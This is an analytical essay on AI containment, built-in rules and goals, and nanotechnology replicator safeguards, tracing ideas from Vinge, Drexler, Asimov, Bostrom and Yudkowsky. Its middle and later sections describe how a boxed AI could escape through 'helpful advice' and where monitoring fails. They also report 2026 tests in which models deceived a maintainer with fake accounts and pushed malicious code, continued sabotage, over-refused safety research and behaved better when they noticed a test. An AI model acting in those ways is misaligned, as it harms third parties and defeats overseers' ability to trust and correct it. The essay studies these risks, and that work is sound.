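The "rules" in Vinge's summary have some basis in what Drexler wrote about AI, but the "physical confinement" seems to come from his plans for replicators. Drexler was wary of relying on walls against intelligent opponents. He warned that "no fixed wall will be proof against large-scale, organized malice", and thought it would be much harder to stop people stealing assemblers than to stop assemblers getting out, because thieves are intelligent. Vinge's objection to confinement applies the same worry to an intelligent machine inside the walls.

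### A prisoner with a faster clock

Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that such a prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

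In a slightly changed version for the *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge has the prisoner simply come up with "a way to escape". The original wording makes a better argument, because a keeper can respond to a threat to the walls by building thicker ones, but thicker walls don't protect against advice the keeper has asked for.

A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so a prisoner that thinks a million times faster than its keepers lives through a year in about 32 seconds of their time.

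| Time for the keepers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 10 minutes | 19 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years |

Vinge guessed that a mind like this would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". That should not reassure its keepers much, because by its own clock it would have been thinking for longer than writing has existed.

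Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. The keepers use the machine's answers, since otherwise they would have no reason to keep it.
2. Between one question and the next, the machine has years to think.
3. In that time it finds an answer that helps the keepers and also leads to its release.
4. The keepers cannot tell this answer from a harmless one.
5. They act on it.

Vinge even grants that the machine's confinement could be physically perfect. Real confinement has flaws, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. But the last three steps of his argument need more support than he gave them.

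### Why the prisoner might stay

Readers who imagine themselves confined to Vinge's house want to leave because people hate captivity. A machine doesn't hate captivity unless its makers or its training gave it that feeling. If it is content to answer questions, it can think for 57,000 years without looking for a way out.

This doesn't solve the problem, because freedom is useful for many other purposes. A machine whose only aim is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and might want to leave for that reason alone. Its keepers would need to know that it had no such aim, or that it did not pursue its aims beyond answering the question it was given. If they knew that much, they would depend far less on confinement.

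Vinge also assumed that more time would give a fast-thinking prisoner the necessary insight. But he called such a prisoner only weakly superhuman, and his own comparison with a speeded-up dog suggests that a million years of human-like thought might not produce much that is beyond people.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner may not need superhuman insight. Human prisoners have sometimes talked their way out with ordinary abilities and a few years to think. But the prisoner does need to know about its keepers, and thinking faster does not bring that knowledge any sooner. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than a keeper who takes one minute to reply to each message, it waits almost two years for every reply. A thousand replies would take the keeper less than 17 hours and the prisoner 1,900 years, but they would give the prisoner no more facts than they would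 give a slow mind.

In his fifth chapter, Drexler separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. A machine with complete knowledge of batteries but none of people would struggle to write advice with a hidden purpose. The most capable systems of 2026 are not limited in this way, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

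### Checking the advice

Whether keepers can check an answer depends heavily on the question. Suppose they ask for the two prime numbers whose product is a certain 200-digit number. Finding them may be very hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them and see at once whether the answer is right. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is similar, because a simple program can check each step without knowing how anyone found it. A false proof fails this check even if the prisoner had an extra thousand years to work on it.

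The battery is harder to check, because engineers can test whether it works and take it apart but may still not understand every feature of the design. Advice on how to run an economy is harder still. Its effects may take ten years to appear, and by then the keepers will have acted on much more advice. Drexler's sealed laboratories were safe partly because people could try out dangerous devices inside them, but an economic policy can't be tested that way because it has to work on real people.

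Confinement therefore protects best when the keepers ask narrow technical questions whose answers they can test. Vinge's argument is strongest against keepers who want guidance about human affairs, which Good hoped to get from his political and economic machines.

Keepers can also have several machines check one another's answers. If each of five independent reviewers misses a harmful answer one time in ten, all five miss it only once in 100,000. The calculation fails if the reviewers share a blind spot, and copies of one machine, or machines that learned from the same material, may share many.

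Being able to check a machine's answers does not help keepers who are too rushed to do it. Drexler warned that with advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal", and he wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead so they could proceed cautiously. A laboratory that spends six months on each design will fall behind one that spends a week. Confinement works much better when the leader has time to spare than when two rivals are level.

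The keepers of a confined machine may also choose to release it. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and a few volunteers role-played this in written conversations, and some of those playing the keeper agreed to release the "machine". However, a few games between people are weak evidence about real machines and trained keepers.

### Chalmers and Heylighen

The philosopher David Chalmers returned to confinement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He suggested people could build the first advanced systems inside simulated worlds and watch how they behaved before giving them any influence over the real one. He called the ideal version a "leakproof" singularity, in which no information passes between the simulation and the outside. But he thought a perfectly leakproof singularity would be pointless, because people must at least observe the systems to learn anything from them, and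 observing them lets information out.

Chalmers's argument supports Vinge's point without assuming that the machine thinks faster than its users. Any use of the machine gives it a way to affect them. Chalmers also considered the information that goes into the machine. He argued that builders should be careful about what they give it, because a system that knows nothing about the people outside has less information it can use to influence them.

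Channels differ in size, however. A machine that may answer only yes or no gives out one bit of information per question, so twenty answers allow about a million different messages (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A page of English holds about 3,000 letters at roughly one bit each, which allows about 2³⁰⁰⁰ messages. The keepers can make the channel as narrow as they like, but narrowing it makes the machine less useful. Even one bit can cause a disaster, for example if the machine falsely answers that a reactor is safe to start and the keepers have no other way to find out.

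The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published a collection of replies to Chalmers. The forum post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* lists them, and two have titles about confinement. In "Leakproofing the Singularity", the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem. He proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligence, but claimed only that it might delay the harm.

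Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, made a more radical argument in "Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012). He thought intelligence develops through constant, detailed interaction with the world, which requires senses that take in a great deal and actions that have consequences. A mind sealed in a box has neither, so it would never become superintelligent. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from the whole network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "global brain" and which nobody could confine to a box.

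If Heylighen is right, the confined machine is harmless but also useless, so his argument gives little help to anyone who wants a superintelligence's answers. It applies best to a mind that has been confined from the beginning. Developers today first train a system on a vast record of human activity and have it practise on computers and tools, and only then decide how much to confine it. Such a system would still know a lot about the world, as would a person who lost all contact with it at forty. The record is old and second-hand, though, so Heylighen could still be right that a closed system would eventually fall behind one that can run experiments.

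### Advice and bounded tasks

Confinement restricts what a machine can reach, while limited autonomy restricts what it may decide. A program that advises a bank on loans may read the whole internet, but it has no autonomy if staff make every decision. A program that trades shares inside a sealed simulation has complete autonomy but cannot affect anything outside.

Limited autonomy comes in two forms. The machine either only advises, leaving every action to people, or carries out a bounded task within limits that people set beforehand. For example, it might pay invoices below a certain sum until the end of the month.

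Drexler's book contains an early plan for machines that only advise. He thought that a machine able to mimic a person might need to resemble one, but that "an automated engineering system probably doesn't". He and the programmer Mark Miller were working on an Agora system, named after the Greek word for a meeting place and market. It would consist of many independent programs that sell services to one another. Most would be simple specialists. Some of these would suggest a change to a design, and others would analyse it. The system as a whole might produce extraordinary designs without any part having plans of its own. Drexler also expected the system to be hard for any group to seize, because many people would write the parts and many machines would run them.

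The Agora is a better answer to Vinge than confinement, because it contains no machine that wants to escape. A program that calculates the stress in a beam doesn't think about its operators between questions. This answer depends on nobody building a single machine that does the whole job and has aims of its own.

Vinge was also interested in machine advice, but he thought existing decision-support systems might be too much like oracles. In 1993 he suggested research on "more symmetrical" systems, in which the user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user. A user who can ask why, and can tell the program to try again, will understand the advice better than one who only receives a verdict. But each further exchange also lets more information pass between the machine and the user.

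### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler returned to the subject thirty years later in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). He argued that early discussions of advanced AI had relied on ideas about human thinking because the AI of the time was rudimentary. Developers had since built real systems, some of them better than people at particular tasks, and he thought it made more sense to start from those.

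Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the full version, *Reframing superintelligence: Comprehensive AI services as general intelligence*, in 2019 (EA Forum, *Eric Drexler*). In it, Drexler describes a superintelligence as a large collection of services, each with a task, a budget and an end point. Together they could do everything a single superhuman mind could, including developing new services. One service might propose a change to a learning method, another might test it and a third might look for faults. AI research could then speed up enormously, as Good had predicted, without any single machine having the goal of improving itself.

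Drexler also distinguishes competence from learning. A surgeon needs years of training, but could perform tomorrow's operation without learning anything from it. Developers could similarly train a system, stop it from learning further, and use it for one kind of work. It would be highly capable without building up experience and plans of its own over the years.

Drexler's position on trust has shifted. In 1986 he argued that people could make AI trustworthy. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* appeared in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, on 7 January 2025. In the subtitle he asks how people can trust entities smarter than themselves and answers, "We don't have to." The idea goes back to his early remark that only some systems need to be trustworthy, but he now thinks even less trust is needed, just as an accountant doesn't need to trust a client whose receipts she can check.

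The comparison also suggests a difficulty in making the services work together. A company that buys one service to find customers, another to write to them and a third to set prices still needs somebody to decide what they should jointly achieve. A person can do this, but slowly. If another service does it, with a long-term goal and permission to give orders to the rest, the company has built the kind of agent that Drexler said it would not need.

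### Why customers want machines that act

The main objection to limited autonomy is commercial. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a machine that can act will outcompete one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person and can learn faster by choosing its own experiments. Vinge had made a similar argument about machines bound by rules in 1993, predicting that competition would favour the less restricted machine.

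Waiting for human approval can make a machine much slower. Suppose a piece of office work takes 200 steps and the machine needs ten seconds for each. Without human approval, it finishes in 33 minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving every step, the job takes more than seven hours, and the person might as well have done it without help. But if only the five irreversible steps require approval, the job takes 43 minutes. Most of the delay comes from asking for approval when it hardly matters, so machines given bounded tasks should survive competition much better than machines that only advise.

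Later developments broadly fit this. In McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI*, 23% of respondents said their organisations were already scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps of a job) somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with them. The figures are self-reported, and "experimenting" may not mean much, but the survey predates the rapid improvement of 2026.

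Anthropic has gone much further. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development. The company's agents made about a billion decisions that month, and reviewing each for just one second would have taken about 1,650 people working full time.

The figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines would only advise, at least at an AI company, where people understand the machines best and have most reason to worry about them. An AI company is not a typical customer, and other businesses may be more cautious. The idea that machines would be kept to bounded tasks has held up better, since people still set Claude's goals and supervised it, but Claude's share of the work grew so fast during 2026 that those bounds are clearly widening.

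Drexler's prediction about services has been partly right. Developers did not need a machine with lifelong goals to automate much of AI research, and a typical agent stops when it finishes its task. But customers have not settled for narrow systems. The same general model writes programs, answers letters and plans research, and companies sell it as an agent. In June 2025 Drexler subtitled a newsletter essay "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". That idea allows for general models within a larger collection of services, but it also makes his theory harder to test.

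Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are there on purpose. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was persistent. Limits on which accounts and machines an agent can reach depend less on its cooperation than instructions do. But these limits are a form of confinement, and customers loosen them every time they give an agent another password so that it can do more.

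## Rules and goals built into the machine

Besides limiting an agent's access to accounts and networks, builders can put restraints in the machine itself, either as rules it has to follow or as goals that give it no reason to do harm. A machine with the right goals would be safe even if its access were unlimited.

The best-known rules of this kind come from fiction. In 1940 Isaac Asimov, a young American writer who later taught biochemistry, worked out three laws of robotics with his editor, John W. Campbell. He was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and wanted to write about robots that engineers had designed sensibly. In short, the laws are:

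1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this would break the First or Second Law.

By the 1990s many readers, including computer scientists, took these laws for granted. In 1993 Vinge cited them as the obvious way to control a superhuman mind from within.

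### Loopholes in Asimov's laws

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about robot design. He sorted the ways the laws go wrong and asked whether real engineers could avoid those failures.

Many of the failures come from how robots interpret words. A robot told to pull a control bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the machine, because the robot is much stronger than the person who gave the order. A robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. The word "human" causes the most trouble, because whoever defines it decides whom the First Law protects. In one story, a robot concludes that another robot is human, and fitter to give orders than other humans are.

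Other failures come from ignorance. One robot obeys an order to add a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves the milk, and the person who drinks it dies. Neither robot knows that its action will harm anyone. The First Law can prevent only the harm that a robot foresees.

The laws can also conflict. In "Runaround", the 1942 story that first stated them, someone casually orders a robot to approach a dangerous place. The robot has an unusually strong drive to protect itself, and it circles the danger at the distance where that drive balances its drive to obey. The laws rank obedience above self-protection, so the robot should have gone in, but its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of ranking them. A strict ranking would prevent the deadlock, but then a robot would destroy itself to carry out even the most trivial order.

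Someone also has to make sure that the machine contains the laws. In another story, robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots without the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to.

In 1985 Asimov added a law that ranked above the others, under which a robot must not harm humanity or allow humanity to come to harm. His robots decide that they are better judges of humanity's interests than people are and begin to steer history, so people lose control without any rebellion. Clarke thought the laws would also have to stop robots from helping to build other robots that weren't subject to them. This would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, where machines design their successors. He ended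 up with seven laws after adding everything the stories seemed to require, and he doubted that anyone could turn them into a specification for programmers.

Clarke concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots, but Asimov's stories can't establish that much. Asimov admitted that he liked the laws because they were just ambiguous enough to supply him with plots, and rules chosen for their loopholes don't represent all possible rules. Even without the stories, though, it is clear that "harm" is vague and that a robot can cause harm it doesn't foresee.

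Clarke expected that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with their effects scattered across the whole system, so that engineers could not replace one value with another. This is one of his less noticed remarks, but it is a fair description of modern neural networks.

### A definition of harm for software

In *The First Law of Robotics*, University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make the First Law precise enough for a program to follow. They started with a program whose user tells it to get a disk below 90% full. The program has no ill will, but it does what the user asked by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

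Their solution was to give the program two kinds of constraint, which they called "dont-disturb" and "restore". Let W₀ be a description of the world when the program receives its order, and Wⱼ a description of it after the program's j-th action, with n actions in all. Let C be a condition that the user cares about. Then:

- dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it must still be true in every Wⱼ, from W₁ to Wₙ.
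- restore(C) means that if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the user's order itself requires C to be false.

To protect the documents, the user applies dont-disturb to the condition that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the program checks whether the deletion would make that condition false. If it would, the program has to prevent that, in this case by copying the file to tape first. If it can't, it must drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space, and if there is none, it must refuse the order. The restore constraint is for tidiness, such as compressing files again after reading them. Unlike dont-disturb, it gives way to a direct order.

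The definition counts only new damage. If a private file is already open to everyone when the program starts, the program doesn't have to close it. A program that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another.

Weld and Etzioni left out half of Asimov's First Law, which requires robots to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. They considered including the duty to prevent harm, but expected users to find such a program extremely annoying. It might also neglect its work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

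The method works only if the program knows everything relevant about its world, nothing else changes that world while it acts, and each action has a completely predictable result. Those assumptions are tolerable for a single hard disk, but none of them holds for a machine that advises a government. Even on the disk, the user has to think of every condition worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni called their paper "a call to arms" and did not claim to have found the right definition of harm.

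Later roboticists moved some of the responsibility back to people. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) pointed out that no one can guarantee that a robot will act correctly and in time in every situation. Their own first law requires the people who deploy a robot to make sure that the robot and its operators together meet high standards of safety.

### Vinge's price for safety

Vinge found Asimov's idea attractive. He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. But he didn't think anyone would get one, because rules "strict enough to be safe" would make a machine clearly inferior to one without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

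This argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that safety rules make machines less capable, and that buyers will choose capability over safety.

Rules make a machine less capable mainly when it can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose a machine receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its rule stops 99% of the harmful requests but also mistakenly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests and still let one harmful request through. If that single failure could be a catastrophe, the builders have to tighten the rule, which makes the machine even less useful. Vinge had this situation in mind, but a more intelligent machine might be better at telling the two apart, and safety rules would then limit its usefulness less as its ability grew.

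How much a rule holds a machine back also depends on what the rule restricts. Suppose two machines double in ability every four months. A rule that removes 10% of one machine's ability leaves it about 18 days behind the other, and that delay never grows. A rule that makes it improve 10% more slowly, perhaps because people must check each change, holds it back much more in the long run. After three years the unrestricted machine is 512 times as capable as it was at the start, and the restricted one only 274 times. Competition would therefore put the most pressure on rules about self-improvement, the rules that matter most in an intelligence explosion.

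Weld and Etzioni made the opposite prediction about buyers, expecting society to reject autonomous programs unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Which prediction is right depends largely on who suffers when something goes wrong. Suppose a machine without rules would earn a company an extra $500,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year, so the rules are well worth having. A company that had to pay for all the damage would want them too, but one that had to pay for less than a quarter would do better without them. No company could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so Vinge's prediction about buyers is most plausible for the worst dangers.

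Recent tests suggest that safety and usefulness do not have to trade off as neatly as Vinge supposed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models will sabotage AI safety research. In earlier rounds, models often refused to help with such research, which is the kind of loss of usefulness Vinge predicted. AISI later found almost no refusals from two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It also placed models partway through tasks where sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 was therefore helpful without being less safe on this measure. AISI advised caution because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

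### Bostrom and the park benches

A rule that works against a machine's goals gives the machine a reason to look for loopholes. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom addressed the goals themselves. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily revolt against its makers and choose a worthier purpose. He doubted that this tendency was a law even of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology.

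To illustrate this, he imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind and found it difficult only "to imagine why somebody would choose to build such a superintelligence."

On this argument, the makers' values would determine the outcome. Bostrom suggested that the future might contain a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Once events were on a track, they would follow it to the end. The machine would not change its most fundamental values, so it would go wrong only if its makers made a serious mistake.

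He did not explain why the values would stay fixed, but later writers did. According to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, keeping its original goals is one of the things that would help a machine achieve almost any goal. If the bench-making machine came to prefer poetry, it would make fewer benches. That would be bad by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

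This argument is a good answer to the fear of a spontaneous revolt. Vinge conceded in 1993 that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon", because it would not inherit millions of years of deadly competition. But the argument also implies that mistakes would be more dangerous, because a machine that protects good values from change would protect bad ones just as firmly, even from engineers who had noticed their error.

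Bostrom's confidence in 1998 therefore depended on serious mistakes being rare. The park bench example made them seem rare because nobody would want a universe full of benches. But Weld and Etzioni's user lost documents without wanting to, so a mistake can happen even when nobody wants the result.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who in 1998 put the Singularity ahead of humanity, thought it was "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because the symbols that make up a goal can come to mean something else as the machine changes. An instruction to serve humans fails if "humans" can mean robots, or if "serve" can mean exterminate. He credited the idea partly to Asimov. He thought elaborate safeguards would only make matters worse, so he advised programmers never to lie to an AI and never to "attempt to control it except with truthful logic".

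Yudkowsky proposed what he called an interim goal system, in which the machine starts without a final goal. It reasons that if anything is truly worth doing, a more intelligent mind is more likely to find out what it is, so the machine pursues greater intelligence in the meantime. Because this goal depends entirely on the reasoning behind it, Yudkowsky hoped the machine would stop if the reasoning went wrong, whereas a machine with an imposed goal would carry on.

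This plan has two large gaps. A machine that reasons badly may not notice, and it could as easily "prove" that a terrible goal is correct as conclude that it has no goal. The plan also depends on morality being a matter of fact that a mind can discover by thinking and will then act on. Yudkowsky stated this assumption and admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if it was false. In that case, the machine would gather intelligence and resources to find an answer that does not exist.

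By 2001 he had reversed his advice. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal, he argued that programmers should make friendliness towards people the machine's highest goal, and that every other goal, including self-improvement, should serve it. He still disliked safeguards that treat the machine as an enemy, and still worried about what words would come to mean. His new solution was for the machine to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about its goal, not as the goal itself.

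Suppose the programmers have told a machine to make people happy. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they simply want people to smile and a 40% chance that they want people's lives to go well. It proposes to fix everyone's face in a permanent smile, and the programmers are horrified. They would almost certainly object if they wanted good lives (say 99%), and would hardly ever object if they only wanted smiles (say 1%). By the ordinary rules of probability, the machine should now be about 98.5% sure that they want good lives:

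(0.4 × 0.99) / (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.985

A machine that followed its instruction literally would have learned nothing from the objection. This method also has a weakness, because the programmers must somehow make the machine care about what they meant. If they fail, it will go ahead even though it understands that they are horrified.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's largest change of mind was about whether intelligence would lead to good goals by itself. In 1998 he had relied on a superintelligence to discover what was good and act accordingly. In blog posts ten years later, he called this a mistake of his youth. He argued that a mind could be extremely intelligent and have any goal at all, so people had to supply a good one. He had already suggested in 2004 that a machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called "coherent extrapolated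 volition". In a later passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

### How the mistake came to look likely

Yudkowsky had thus moved towards the view Bostrom stated in 1998, that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom soon moved closer to Yudkowsky's old worry about goals that turn out to mean the wrong thing. *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways in which humanity might end. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to do so. In 2003 he replaced the park benches with paperclips, and this time he explained that a well-meaning team might build such a machine by making a bad mistake in designing its goals.

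In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether doom was the default outcome. He still believed that a superintelligence would keep its goals, but he now stressed that a pointless goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is much easier to specify than one that includes everything people care about. He added that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. On this view, designers could make a serious mistake without wanting anything as odd as park benches.

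MIRI makes the same point using the example of a machine ordered to maximise human happiness. A superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a better world. The order sounds simple because it is short, but philosophers have failed for centuries to say exactly what happiness is. MIRI adds that testing might not reveal the mistake, because a weak machine with bad goals could do best by pretending to be benevolent until it was powerful.

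This argument fits the machines that people imagined in 2001 better than those of 2026. MIRI expected a superintelligence to act only on exact specifications. Today's models have learned from human writing that people do not want to live in jars, so confusion about the meaning of "serve" or "happiness" has become a smaller danger. A machine might still not act on what it has learned, and the tests of 2026 give some evidence about whether it does.

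### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could hack, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems on 28 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in this way in nine of 43 runs.

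AISI (2026) recounts that, in the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. If the maintainer had accepted, the code could have reached everyone who used the software. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm to anyone. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI's researchers then replayed the test in simulated copies of the original setting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on bad arguments, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but similar results appeared in models from other companies.

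Bostrom was right that a machine could do harm without an urge to revolt. Nothing in these reports suggests that Mythos 5 resented its makers or wanted freedom. It had a hacking task, and attacking the project was a way to complete it. In a separate assessment of other security incidents, Anthropic similarly found that its models were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

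The incident fits less well with his claim that a machine will have its makers' values unless they make a serious mistake. Anthropic did not want a model that would deceive a stranger to finish a test. If this counts as a serious mistake, then serious mistakes need not be rare. Developers who shape a model's behaviour by training can make this kind of mistake without writing down a wrong goal.

The incident also seems to support Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about imposed goals. A model that has learned not to harm real people can get round this by deciding that the people are not real, much as Asimov's robots changed the meaning of "human". But the replays suggest that this reasoning was partly an excuse, since Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. That also counts against Yudkowsky's old remedy, because being able to give the right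 answer did not stop the model. Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, but its behaviour gives little support to the hope that a mind will do what is right once it has worked out what that is.

The test conditions matter too, and AISI conceded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. A model that has been through many simulated tests also has some reason to suspect that the next one is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model has said that it thinks nothing is real. The advice seems sensible, because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use.

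Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, developers are learning to correct the mistake; otherwise they have the problem MIRI described, in which good behaviour during a test is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

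### Trained to behave, or too weak to do harm

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

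METR's judgement bears on Bostrom's 1998 position. If good values were keeping people safe, making the models more capable would do no harm and might help, but if people are safe because the models are weak, each improvement removes some of the protection. METR's doubts about the report also raise again Clarke's problem of checking that the laws are in the machine. Asimov could tell his readers that they were, but nobody can yet read a neural network well enough to be sure.

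Research on correcting mistakes that have already been found is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, as Asimov's mind-reading robot did.

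This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's early argument, in which every attempt to impose a goal makes matters worse. Developers can evidently change a model's behaviour in a direction they choose, and machines can help. But the models were small, and the researchers already knew which failures to look for and how to measure them. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could score highly on all ten.

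## Self-replicating nanotechnology: the gray goo argument and the proposed safeguards

A replicator copies itself whenever its instructions, fuel and surroundings allow, so an engineer can stop it by taking away any of these. It cannot recognise a test and behave well only for that reason, as a language model might. Drexler proposed many safeguards that remove one of these conditions in *Engines of Creation*, because he thought that one bad failure might be enough to destroy life on Earth.

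### A copy every 1,000 seconds

Drexler's assembler would position reactive molecules with a computer-controlled arm. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the arm's push could supply energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. Drexler thought assemblers could copy themselves, though he did not expect them to be able to make everything that could exist.

To copy itself, an assembler needs complete instructions for building itself, a computer to read them, and a supply of fuel and parts. Drexler estimated that the whole machine would contain about a billion atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, roughly the pace of a fast enzyme, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as quickly as the fastest bacteria divide.

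In his fourth chapter he imagined one such replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so a machine that worked alone would make 36 copies. But each copy also makes copies, and the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days, if the chemicals had not run out long before then.

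The 68 billion machines would weigh less than two milligrams, so someone glancing at the bottle after ten hours might notice nothing. If replicators could somehow eat every living thing, a single one would need about 105 doublings, or 29 hours, to turn the biosphere's carbon into copies. With ten doublings left, less than three hours before the end, they would have used only about a thousandth of that carbon.

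### From the bottle to the biosphere

Drexler feared replicators that could live outdoors, rather than ones in a bottle, which are harmless once their chemicals run out. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he warns that artificial "plants" could be dangerous even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986, and that tough "bacteria" that eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

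None of this requires intelligence. A weed takes over a garden because it grows faster than the other plants and nobody pulls it up in time. Drexler pointed out that gray goo need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to emphasise that machines less interesting than crabgrass could still win an evolutionary contest.

The difficult step in his argument is from machines that copy themselves in a bottle to machines that copy themselves in a forest. A factory replicator could run on purified ingredients, but gray goo would have to break down wood, soil and flesh. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which lists five things that gray goo would have to do in one tiny package: move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computer, break down random chemicals, and build new machines from the results.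 A useful factory machine needs only some of these abilities, so one that fell on the floor would probably stop working.

This makes an accident much less likely than Drexler's early warnings suggested, but it is less reassuring about someone who deliberately tries to combine all five.

### Safeguards against escape

Drexler first proposed isolating the replicators, either behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. He then wanted to make them unable to survive an escape.

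One proposed safeguard is to give each machine a counter that limits how many times it can copy itself. If the counter drops by one with each copy, and the new machine starts at that lower number, a machine that starts at 20 can produce a population of only about a million. Even together, these would be far too small to see. A factory that needed a kilogram of very small replicators would have to start the counter at about 59.

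Another safeguard is to make the machine depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. The machine can copy itself in the vat, where people supply the vitamin, but it runs out of the vitamin soon after leaving. Designers could also make the machine work only at a temperature or pressure found in the laboratory.

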